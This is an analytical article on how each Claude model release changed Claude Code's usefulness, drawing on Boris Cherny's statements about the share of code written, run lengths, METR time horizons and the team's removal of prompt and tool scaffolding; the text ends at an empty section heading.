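# Boris Cherny on how successive Claude models changed what Claude Code could do

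## What Cherny says each model could do, and how much of his code it wrote

Boris Cherny is a software engineer at Anthropic. He created Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with its Claude language models, and leads its development. In interviews and posts since 2025, he has said that the tool became useful mainly because its underlying models improved, and he has given dates and percentages with that claim.

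Casey Newton describes Cherny's career in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, a Platformer interview from late May 2026. Cherny studied economics, dropped out of college to run a startup, worked at a hedge fund and spent five years as a principal engineer at Meta. In September 2024 he joined Anthropic, on a small team called Labs that tried out product ideas, and nobody told him to build a coding tool.

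Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that works on a programming task in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. If a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, the model requests a test run, and the program around the model runs the test and returns the error message. The model then opens the relevant file, edits it and runs the test again. The programmer can approve each step or let the loop run on its own. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a May 2025 podcast interview, Cherny described the tool as an agent in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

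His account runs through these models (Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, Opus the larger and more expensive one):

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: June 2024, with an upgraded version in October 2024
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: February 2025, together with the public launch of Claude Code
- Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4: May 2025 (a smaller update, Opus 4.1, followed in August)
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: September 2025
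- Claude Opus 4.5: November 2025

### Model by model

When Cherny arrived, the coding products on the market were code editors with a model attached. He told Platformer that the best 3.5 Sonnet could do was "fancy autocomplete", where the programmer started a line and the model finished it. His stories from that autumn suggest it could do more than that.

Cherny describes his first pull request at Anthropic in Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), a podcast interview with him and Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposed set of code changes submitted for review and merging.) The colleague helping him settle in rejected the PR because he had written it by hand, and told him to use Clide, an internal research project that came before Claude Code. Clide took about a minute to start, had to index the code first, and took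 five minutes to do the job. But it produced the change from a single description of the task, running on 3.5 Sonnet. Cherny still had to fix something, even though the task was basic.

The other story is about his own prototype, a small chat program he wrote to learn how Anthropic's programming interface worked. He gave the model one tool, which let it run bash commands in the terminal, and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short program in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, to look up the song in his music player. Cherny doesn't know AppleScript and says it would not have occurred to him to answer the question with code.

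This was also 3.5 Sonnet, so the first big jump in his account came from giving an existing model a tool. Cherny calls this "product overhang", meaning that a model already has abilities that no product yet lets people use. The idea is sensible, but it qualifies the claim that better models were responsible for most of the improvement.

Cherny recalls using the prototype mostly to operate Git, the program that tracks versions of code, and to run other routine commands, according to Versolexis's machine-made transcript of his February 2026 appearance on the Lightcone, a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator. The first real coding use was writing unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of a larger one. A mistake in a test does less harm, and the model was "still pretty bad" even at those. Even so, a fifth of Anthropic's engineers started using the tool on the first day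 of its internal release, according to Platformer.

Claude Code launched publicly with 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Cherny later said that it wasn't very good at coding at the time, and that he still wrote most of his code by hand.

In the Every interview, one of the two guests places the "magic moment", when Claude Code plainly worked, at Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The captions don't name the speaker, but it is very probably Cherny, because the remark follows directly from the story of the rejected PR and the first prototype. The host, Dan Shipper, had just placed the same moment one model earlier, at 3.7 Sonnet. When a tool reaches that point depends a good deal on who is using it and for what.

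Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model when that interview came out in October 2025. At the time, Cherny sorted his work by difficulty. He expected Claude to finish some tasks on the first attempt, and he turned to something else while it worked. For harder features, the kind that used to take a few hours of engineering time, he agreed on a plan with Claude before it wrote any code. In Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), a written summary of the same conversation, he says it is unrealistic to expect every task to succeed on the first attempt. He estimated that planning first doubled or tripled the odds of success on complex tasks.

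Cherny has said many times that he stopped writing code by hand with Opus 4.5, and his statements fit the model's release date of November 24. Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes a post from late January in which he says he had not written any for "two+ months", not even small edits. That goes back to the second half of November. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a write-up of a talk he gave in March, says he had written no code since November. The Platformer interview of late May puts the period at "over six months".

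One of Cherny's statements suggests an earlier date than November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*, reports that Cherny said at a conference in June that he hadn't written code by hand for eight months. That would mean he stopped in October, when Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model. November is more likely, because Cherny prefaced the number with "I think" and the other dates agree with one another. He may still have nearly stopped before Opus 4.5 arrived, in which case that model gets credit for a change already well under way.

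Of the models that came afterwards, he has singled out Fable 5, from June 2026, as the largest step since Opus 4.5.

### How much of the code

Cherny's percentages describe several different bodies of code, so they don't form a single rising trend. The table needs one more source, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), a podcast interview from March.

| Date of statement | Whose code, and when | Share written by Claude | Source |
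|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Code's codebase | 80–90% | Latent Space |
| January 2026 | Cherny's own, for two months or more | 100% | Nolan |
| January 2026 | The rest of Anthropic | "pretty much 100%" | Nolan |
| January 2026 (Anthropic spokesperson) | All of Anthropic | 70–90% | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Claude Code's codebase | about 90% | Nolan |
| February 2026 | Cherny's own, at the launch in February 2025 | about 10% | Versolexis |
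| February 2026 | Cherny's own, since Opus 4.5 | 100% | Versolexis |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, depending on the team | 70–90% | Versolexis |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, on average | about 80% | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| May 2026 | Claude Code's codebase, for over six months | 100% | Platformer |

The figures of 10% for February 2025 and 80–90% for May 2025 are hard to reconcile. WorkOS, the company that presented another interview with Cherny, also gives 10% as the starting figure, so the low number was not a slip of the tongue.

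One figure is a share of the code Cherny himself produced, and the other is a share of the whole codebase, to which his team also contributed. This difference can explain the gap only if Cherny wrote a small part of the codebase. If he wrote a fraction *w* of it, Claude was responsible for 10% of his part, and everybody else used Claude for every line, then Claude's share of the whole is 0.1*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.9*w*. For this to reach 80%, *w* can be at most 22%, and for 90% it can be at most 11%. Those are small fractions for the creator of a tool whose original team, as Wu told Latent Space, was three people, even though the calculation assumes the highest possible Claude use by his colleagues.

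Tests may explain some of the gap between the two numbers, if the codebase figure includes them and Cherny leaves them out when he thinks of "my code". In the same May interview, he said he had not written a unit test by hand in many months, and Wu added that the project had a lot of them.

The share of Cherny's own code that Claude wrote may have risen steeply between February and May. Anthropic released no new Claude model between 3.7 Sonnet in late February and Claude 4 on May 22, after the interview, so any steep rise must have come from improvements to the tool or from people learning how to use it. That is the opposite of what one would expect if new models drove the increase. Or one of the figures may be off. Cherny recalled the 10% a year later ("maybe like 10%") and estimated the 80–90% on the spot, and he gave no count for either. The May figure at least described the code as it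 was at the time.

In May, Cherny described how the remaining 10–20% of the code got written. Claude usually wrote the first version, and a person took over if it wasn't good enough. He preferred to do some things himself from the start, such as intricate changes to how the program structures its data, because he had strong opinions about them and found the work easier to do than to explain. By January 2026 he had handed over even the small edits. So a rise of 10 or 20 points understates the change, because he also gave up the work he had strong opinions about.

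For the same reason, the codebase figure is a poor way to compare later models. It was already 80–90% before Claude 4, so it had little room to rise, however much the models improved. In January 2026, after Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, it was about 90%.

January's 90% also seems to contradict the statement to Platformer that Claude Code had written all of itself for over six months, a period that includes January. Here the denominator can do the explaining, if one number covers all the code then in the product and the other only new code. Cherny agreed on the Lightcone that 80% of the codebase was less than a couple of months old. If Claude wrote all of that and half of the older fifth, the total comes to 90%. (The half is a guess, for illustration. Neither source specifies which kind of share it means.)

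For the company as a whole, an average of about 80% is consistent with a range of 70–90% across teams. "Pretty much 100%" is too high for the company's code, and progress can't explain the difference because that figure came first. Cherny may have been counting people rather than code, since he said in February that the share was 100% for a lot of people at Anthropic. The spokesperson's range, which Cherny himself gave a few weeks later, is the better estimate, and it means people wrote 10–30% of the code.

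AI's share of code was much lower elsewhere. Nolan cites Microsoft's chief executive, who put the share at his company at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. At a Y Combinator talk in May 2026, Cherny asked a couple of hundred startup founders whether Claude Code wrote all of their code, and half raised their hands. Their companies are tiny and new, with little old code to maintain.

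Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes from a later conversation with the Claude Code team that Claude Tag, a version of Claude inside the chat program Slack, now lands 65% of the team's product engineering PRs. That figure is the share of PRs submitted through Claude Tag, not the share of code Claude wrote, so Claude could have written every line in the other 35% too.

### One month of pull requests

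On December 27, 2025, Cherny posted the most detailed numbers he has given for his own work, which Willison (2025) reproduced. In the previous thirty days he had landed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits (saved steps in the code's history), which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line. A year earlier, he wrote, Claude had struggled to produce bash commands without mishandling quotation marks and other special characters.

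Some division makes the post easier to read:

- 259 PRs in 30 days is 8.6 a day, weekends included.
- 497 commits over 259 PRs is 1.9 commits each.
- 78,000 changed lines over 259 PRs is about 300 lines each, roughly 154 added and 147 removed.
- 40,000 added minus 38,000 removed is a net growth of 2,000 lines, or about 8 per PR.

Cherny rounded both totals, so the true net growth could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,000 lines. Almost all the code added that month replaced other code, which fits his remark on the Lightcone that no part of Claude Code from six months earlier remained. Because of this rewriting, the totals can count the same work more than once. A line that Claude wrote on December 1 and rewrote on December 20 counts as two additions and one removal.

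The post doesn't show how hard the changes were, since a corrected label and a redesigned subsystem each count as one PR. Cherny told Platformer that the codebases he works on are fairly new and simple, and that the model still makes mistakes in the big, complicated codebases at some of Anthropic's customers.

It also doesn't include the time of the people who approved the changes. At Anthropic, Claude does the first review of a PR and a human signs off. Cherny said in February that his personal instructions to Claude Code were two lines: set each PR to merge automatically on approval, and post it in a team channel where someone can "stamp" it. This is a good way to keep 259 PRs moving, but we can't tell from it how closely anyone read them.

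The value of the code is even harder to measure. In the Latent Space interview, Cherny defended counting lines because it is hard to find a better measure. Wu said the team was trying to pin down two alternatives, the time from first commit to merge and the number of features that nobody would otherwise have built. Anthropic has since been more cautious about line counts than Cherny was. Lichtenberg reports that the company put its 2026 code output at roughly eight times the 2021–2025 baseline, then called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because line counts reflect volume more than quality.

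There is no baseline for Cherny himself either, because he has not published a comparable month of handwritten work. December was also unusual because he was travelling, on what he calls a "coding vacation", and coded every day. His rate has changed a lot since. In January, still using Opus 4.5, he reported 22 and 27 PRs on two consecutive days, nearly three times the December average. In February he reported about 20 a day.

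## How long Claude Code could work alone, and how often it needed correcting

Cherny usually shows how much attention Claude Code needs by giving running times, meaning how long it keeps working without a person stepping in. Pull request counts don't show this. His figures rise from 15 seconds in late 2024 to 11 days in July 2026, about 63,000 times as long, but much of that increase comes from comparing an ordinary run with an exceptional one.

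### Running time is not time horizon

The longest run is a record that a single success can set, while a typical run is what a user can expect on an ordinary day. People often confuse both with the time horizon, a figure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its current estimates, explains in its first FAQ answer that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously.

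Suppose a company asks an agent to move 360 files to a new version of a software library. Each file would take a programmer 20 minutes and takes the agent 5, so the agent runs for 30 hours. METR's rules would count this as a 20-minute task done 360 times, rather than a 120-hour task, because 360 people could have split the work. A model with a time horizon of three hours will get most of the files right, and it can redo those that fail tests. The same model will probably fail to fix a single bug that would take a programmer six hours, where each fix reveals a new problem.

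An agent can also run for 30 hours because it is slow or stuck. A capable agent's runs may be short, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### Cherny's running times

| Period | Model | Run length | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 3.5 Sonnet | 15–30 seconds | Typical |
| October 2025 | "the last model", probably Sonnet 4.5 | about 30 hours | Longest |
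| December 2025 | Opus 4.5 | "minutes, hours, and days", with stop hooks | The whole range |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 10–30 minutes | Typical |
| May 2026 | Not named | 5–20 hours | Typical of his overnight runs |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Days to weeks, including an 11-day rewrite of a codebase | Longest |

Claude Code did not get much worse between October and February, though the table may give that impression. The 30 hours was a record, and in the same month Cherny said that most tasks still had a human in the loop.

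The time Claude Code typically worked alone rose from 15–30 seconds to 10–30 minutes in about 15 months, a 40- to 60-fold increase. The longest runs rose from 30 hours to 11 days in nine months, about a ninefold increase, though that compares just two anecdotes.

Even the typical figures don't measure quite the same thing. Cherny told Platformer that early on the tool could run "maybe 30 seconds before going off the rails", so that number marks the point of failure. His later numbers are for how long he left an agent alone, and those runs could end simply because the work was finished. The early number may also be too low as a limit on the model, because Clide's five minutes on Cherny's first pull request, with the same model, ended in a nearly correct change. (Some of the five minutes was Clide being slow.)

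The overnight figure is the hardest to interpret. Cherny said that every night he had hundreds of agents, sometimes thousands, running for 5, 10 or 20 hours. He didn't say what they were working on or how much of the result he kept. Some long-running jobs do little most of the time, such as a routine he described in the same interview that collects user feedback from social networks every half hour. If the overnight agents include jobs like that, their running times are little evidence of how long a model can stay on one problem.

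### What kept the long runs going

The 30-hour run took place in a container, an isolated environment where an agent can run commands with little risk to the rest of the computer. This makes it reasonable to let the agent act without asking permission each time. Claude Code also summarised the conversation automatically as it went, because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and 30 hours of commands and error messages would far exceed that limit. Cherny told Latent Space in May 2025 that the team had tried several more complicated designs before settling on asking Claude to summarise the earlier messages and continuing from the summary.

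Stop hooks matter more. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its loop. A stop hook runs when the model is about to finish, and can check the work and prevent the model from stopping.

Suppose a project has 40 failing tests. The model fixes 12, writes a summary and tries to end its turn. The stop hook runs the tests, finds 28 failures and returns them to the model as a reason to continue. The model fixes another 10 and tries to stop again, and this repeats until every test passes or someone stops the run. With the same model, the hook could turn what might have been a 20-minute run into hours of work.

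In December 2025, Cherny wrote that Claude ran for "minutes, hours, and days" using stop hooks. The longest runs lasted that long partly because a program kept sending the model back to work. Such a run could even reflect a weakness, if the model keeps stopping too early or failing the check.

The model still matters. One that goes off track after 30 seconds will do more damage each time a hook restarts it, whereas a good one uses the error messages to get closer to a solution. Cherny doesn't compare an older and a newer model using the same hook on the same tasks, which would help separate the model's contribution from the hook's.

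### METR's measurements of the same models

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve to the results:

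P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half.

The estimates for the models in Cherny's account are:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: around 50 minutes
- Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4: 68 and 80 minutes
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: below the 2 hours 17 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5
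- Claude Opus 4.5: 4 hours 49 minutes, later revised to 5 hours 20 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours

The first of these comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The last comes from Fox, who warns in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it is probably noisy.

A model's time horizon and the length of its runs don't predict each other. If "the last model" was Sonnet 4.5, its 30-hour run was more than 13 times its time horizon, while Opus 4.6's typical run of 10–30 minutes was at most 1/24 of its time horizon.

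A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised work. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's announcement, which put the length of task that Opus 4.5 completes 80% of the time at only 27 minutes, no better than earlier models. Putting both figures into the formula gives a β of about 0.58, which means the success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. The model would succeed at 63% of two-hour tasks and about a quarter of 30-hour ones, although METR had too few long tasks to test that part of the prediction.

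This unevenness bears on Cherny's claim that Opus 4.5 changed everything. On METR's tests, the model could complete much longer tasks than its predecessors, but it was no more reliable on short ones. Such a model is very useful to a programmer who hands over a four-hour job and checks the result, but less useful to one who wants to stop checking.

The horizons have grown faster in METR's updated data. Fox puts the long-run doubling time at about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced more tasks and new testing software. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, another LessWrong post, this cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was rapid and had become harder to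 measure. METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The individual time horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours.

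The same multiple is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 was above 30 minutes, which is good evidence for Cherny's view that the models of 2025 improved a lot.

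Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. His extrapolation for September 2026 gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. By his ratios, the companies' data give about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He has little or no comparable data from Anthropic, and he is criticising a projection more than METR's measurements, so his ratios can't be applied directly to Claude Code. They are still a reason not to assume that a 12-hour horizon would hold on Cherny's codebase.

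### Whether run lengths jumped with new models

If better models explain the longer runs, run lengths should jump when a new model comes out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the usage data to test this. The study measured how long turns lasted in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

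The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Cherny's typical 10–30 minutes in February was 13 to 40 times the median for users in general.

The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work while the product itself improved.

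That doesn't fit well with the idea that each model brings a distinct step, but the models could still be a cause. Opus 4.5 was the only Opus release in that period, and the chart shows a seven-day average. People also take a while to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in ability could appear as a gradual rise in use.

The longest turns then got somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic points out that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which can lower the figure without anyone changing their habits. If the new users take as many turns as the old ones but no very long ones, the top 0.1% of all turns is the top 0.2% of the old users' turns, so the cutoff drops. The newsletter Latent Space notes that the figure rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6. The rebound is the closest thing to a jump in the data, but it came while the mix of users was changing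 quickly.

Working longer without stopping isn't always better, because a model can do so by guessing when it could have asked the user a sensible question. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

### From checking every step to hiding the steps

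Wu recalls checking every permission prompt with 3.7 Sonnet, the request for approval that Claude Code shows before it edits a file or runs a command. In May 2025 Cherny advised users to catch errors early so that they didn't discover ten minutes later that Claude had taken a wrong path.

Other people were already checking Claude Code's work less closely. By that same month the team had added an auto-accept setting. Wu told Latent Space that many users had come to trust Claude Code and wanted it to edit files, run tests and come back to them later. The newest model was still 3.7 Sonnet, so how much people checked depended on more than the model.

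In early January 2026, Cherny posted that Opus 4.5 saved him time although it was slower, because he had to steer it less. This is plausible. Suppose a fast model takes 4 minutes per attempt and needs three corrections, each taking the programmer 2 minutes. The four attempts and three corrections take 22 minutes. A slower model that takes 8 minutes per attempt and needs one correction finishes in 18 minutes, and the programmer spends 2 minutes correcting it instead of 6. Anyone running several agents at once will care more about saving their own time than about finishing each task sooner.

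In February the team went further and hid file reads from the normal display because, Cherny said, the model was now "on the right track almost every time". Users objected, and the team provided a verbose mode that showed the reads.

The users made a reasonable point, much the same one Cherny had made in May. The list of files is one of the first places where a wrong turn shows. If Claude opens the billing code to fix a login problem, someone who sees this can stop it within seconds. Starting on the right track "almost every time" also still leaves regular errors at high volume. Cherny was landing about 20 pull requests a day that month, so a model that started correctly 95% of the time would still have gone wrong about once a day.

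A drop in corrections can mean that the model makes fewer errors or that people look less closely, and Anthropic's study has evidence of both. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. These interruptions are a poor measure of errors, since only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

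Anthropic's internal figures support Cherny's explanation. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People becoming less careful would not by itself explain the higher success rate. This evidence is limited because Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, so an error that both the user and Claude missed would count as a success with no intervention.

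METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem because it measured how fast a program ran. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Careless checking wouldn't produce that result, since a change that doesn't work doesn't make the script faster. The study was a pilot on a single task, and both models are newer than the one Cherny was praising in January.

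## Which scaffolding better models made unnecessary

Programmers use "scaffolding" or "harness" to mean the instructions, tools, permission checks and loop that turn a language model into an agent. Engineers built some of this to keep models on course, and that part should become unnecessary if models need less correcting. Cherny says most scaffolding is temporary, and his team deletes a good deal of it whenever a new model comes out.

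Cherny told Latent Space in May 2025 that Anthropic can train a behaviour into the model, program it into Claude Code, or leave users to arrange it in their own workflow. Anthropic left users to run many sessions side by side, because they already had tmux, a program for managing terminal windows. It built the summarising of long conversations into Claude Code, because the model couldn't yet do it unaided and users shouldn't have to install something extra. Cherny expected behaviours to move into the model over time. He said that before he joined Anthropic he would have wanted a separate database for an agent's memories, but he had come to feel that "everything is the model".

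### The case for waiting

By February 2026, Cherny was advising startup founders to treat all scaffolding as technical debt, programmers' term for code that helps now but creates work later, according to Versolexis's transcript of the Lightcone episode. He said scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20%, depending on the field, but the next model wipes out that gain. The team must then either build new scaffolding or wait and get the improvement without building anything.

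Suppose a new model arrives every three months, and a team spends one month on scaffolding that raises its agent's success rate from 50% to 58%. Users benefit for two months before the next model reaches 65% without the scaffolding, so the work may still have been worthwhile. Wu told Every in October 2025 that the Claude Code team builds most things it thinks will improve the product, even if it has to remove them three months later, and that it hopes to be able to remove them. On that view, the advice is mainly to remove scaffolding readily, which is easier to follow than never building any.

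Cherny takes the principle from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. A framed copy hangs where the Claude Code team sits. Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge of each subject into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power, eventually did much better. In Cherny's version, the more general model always beats the more specific one.

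Sutton was writing about how to build AI systems, and his essay counts mainly against scaffolding in which engineers write down how to do the work. It counts less against scaffolding that uses more computation, such as a harness that lets a model run tests and try again, or one that has ten agents work on the same bug. Cherny describes multiple agents with separate contexts as a form of "test-time compute", meaning extra computation when the model is in use.

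### Shorter prompts

Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's request, is full of that kind of scaffolding. In October 2025, Cherny told Every that he had deleted about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from it the day before, because Sonnet 4.5 didn't need them as Opus 4.1 had. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), an outside comparison, reports only minor changes in the version that launched with Sonnet 4.5, whose prompt had 169 lines, down from 188. Cherny may have made his cut after that release.

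In 2026, the Claude Code team removed over 80% of the system prompt for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team, reported this in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

One rule that became unnecessary limited comments, the notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. In the old prompt, the team told Claude to write none by default, and never more than one short line. That was wrong for very complex code and for users who liked comments, but the team accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect ones. In the new prompt, the team tells Claude to match the comment density of the surrounding code.

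Wu gave another example on stage in July, which Willison (2026) published in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The prompt used to require Claude to verify every change to the user interface. That is useful for a new page, but it slows down someone who just wants one word replaced. Rules like this are right about 90% of the time, and a model that can recognise the other 10% does better without them.

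The team finds such rules by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. Cherny described the procedure at a Y Combinator event in July, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the talk. When a new model comes out, the team deletes the whole system prompt, then adds it back line by line and measures the effect of each line. The model was slightly smarter with no prompt. The team keeps some lines anyway because they make the product behave as users expect.

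Claude Code now has a different prompt for each model, and the older models still get the full one. This is the best evidence that the newer models made these instructions unnecessary, because the team could have dropped them for every model if they had always been useless.

Still, 80% overstates how much of the text better models made unnecessary, because some of it moved elsewhere. Directions for code review and verifying work went into "skills", files that Claude opens only when it needs them. Instructions for using tools are now in the tools' descriptions, which already contained some of them.

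Cherny also gives Opus 5 too much of the credit. According to The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, he said of the behaviours the old prompt had corrected, "Now Opus 5 just does it." But before Opus 5 came out, Shihipar had told Willison that the prompt cut applied to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

OpenAI has found much the same with its own models. In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%. Deleting instructions can apparently improve results about as much as Cherny thinks scaffolding does.

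### Removed tools, and the advice on CLAUDE.md

The removed tools are weaker evidence for his account. Claude Code once had a tool for listing the files in a directory, called LS after the equivalent terminal command. The team kept it because it enforced users' rules about which directories Claude could not read. The tool became redundant once the permission system could enforce those rules for ordinary terminal commands too. Cherny told Every that removing it left Claude with one less choice to make and less text to read. The team's own engineering made the removal possible, without a new model.

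By July 2026 the team had also replaced the dedicated search tools with terminal commands. It kept the file-editing tool because that tool lets Claude Code display each edit neatly and ask for approval. Wu thought the team could probably remove it for people who no longer approve edits one by one.

Very early versions of Claude Code searched code using retrieval-augmented generation. A program split the codebase into pieces and turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asked a question, the program fetched the pieces whose vectors were closest to the question's. Before most of the models in Cherny's account existed, the team replaced this with what he calls agentic search, in which the model uses ordinary search commands itself. If asked why users get logged out, the model might search for "logout", find a mention of session expiry, search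 for that, and open the file that sets the time limit.

Cherny told Latent Space that agentic search outperformed everything else by a lot, though he was judging mostly by "vibes", with some internal benchmarks. It needs a model that can choose a sensible next search, but his other reasons for preferring it have little to do with the model. An index goes out of date as programmers edit the code, and storing it creates a security risk. Agentic search avoids both problems but is slower and uses more tokens.

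Users write their own scaffolding in CLAUDE.md, a text file of project instructions that Claude Code reads automatically. If the file gets too long, Cherny advises deleting it and adding an instruction back only when the model goes wrong without it. He expects people to need fewer instructions with every model. In July he extended this advice to skills and hooks, and recommended deleting them all every six months.

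His own team's file was only a couple of thousand tokens long in February, but people added to it several times a week. When Cherny saw an avoidable mistake in a colleague's pull request, he would tag Claude and ask it to add a rule. So with Opus 4.6, the team was still regularly finding mistakes that needed new rules.

A better model can make some of those rules unnecessary, such as a reminder to run the tests, but it can't work out a team's unwritten habits. The two lines in Cherny's personal CLAUDE.md record such habits, and Anthropic now advises using most of a CLAUDE.md for a codebase's peculiarities. How short a CLAUDE.md can be therefore depends on the project as well as the model.

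### What happened to plan mode

In plan mode, Claude proposes a plan and writes no code until the user approves. Other coding tools already had such a mode in May 2025, but Cherny told Latent Space that his team had considered one and preferred to let people ask for a plan in their own words. Then he noticed many users typing some version of "don't write any code yet". He built plan mode in about 30 minutes one Sunday night, and it went out on Monday morning. The mode only added a sentence to the prompt asking Claude not to code.

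Cherny estimated that planning first doubled or tripled the odds of success. If he was right, this sentence was worth far more than 10–20%. He told Every in October 2025 that newer models could do more without a plan, and that the team would probably remove plan mode once Claude could tell when a user wanted a plan.

In February 2026, Cherny was starting about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. He said that six months earlier, Claude could still go off track while carrying out a plan. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it stayed on track almost every time once the plan was good. This made plan mode more useful to him, because he no longer had to watch Claude carry out a plan he had approved. He could leave it working in one terminal tab and start planning the next job in another.

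In the same conversation he predicted that plan mode would not last long. Asked whether users might not need to prompt so explicitly in six months, he replied, "Maybe in a month." Claude Code could already enter plan mode on its own, and the team was trying to make it do so whenever a person would have done so.

Plan mode lasted longer than predicted. The Claude Code changelog for November 9, nine months after the prediction, includes a change to the tool Claude uses to leave plan mode (Anthropic, 2026).

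Jared Friedman, one of the Lightcone's hosts, suggested at the time that people ask for a plan partly because they fear the model will head in the wrong direction, and partly to work out what they want. A better model can remove the fear, but it can't settle what the user hasn't decided. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude puts to them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. People are therefore using the planning step, which fits Friedman's explanation, but we don't know how many of the rejected plans were bad and how many made users reconsider what they wanted.

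OpenAI did retire a different planning feature. Its coding agent Codex had a tool that the model used to keep a visible list of its steps, and OpenAI turned the tool off by default from August 31, 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, points out that nobody reads the list in automated runs, so updating it wastes tokens. One would expect this sort of planning to go first, because no person has to approve the list.

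### How much the harness contributes

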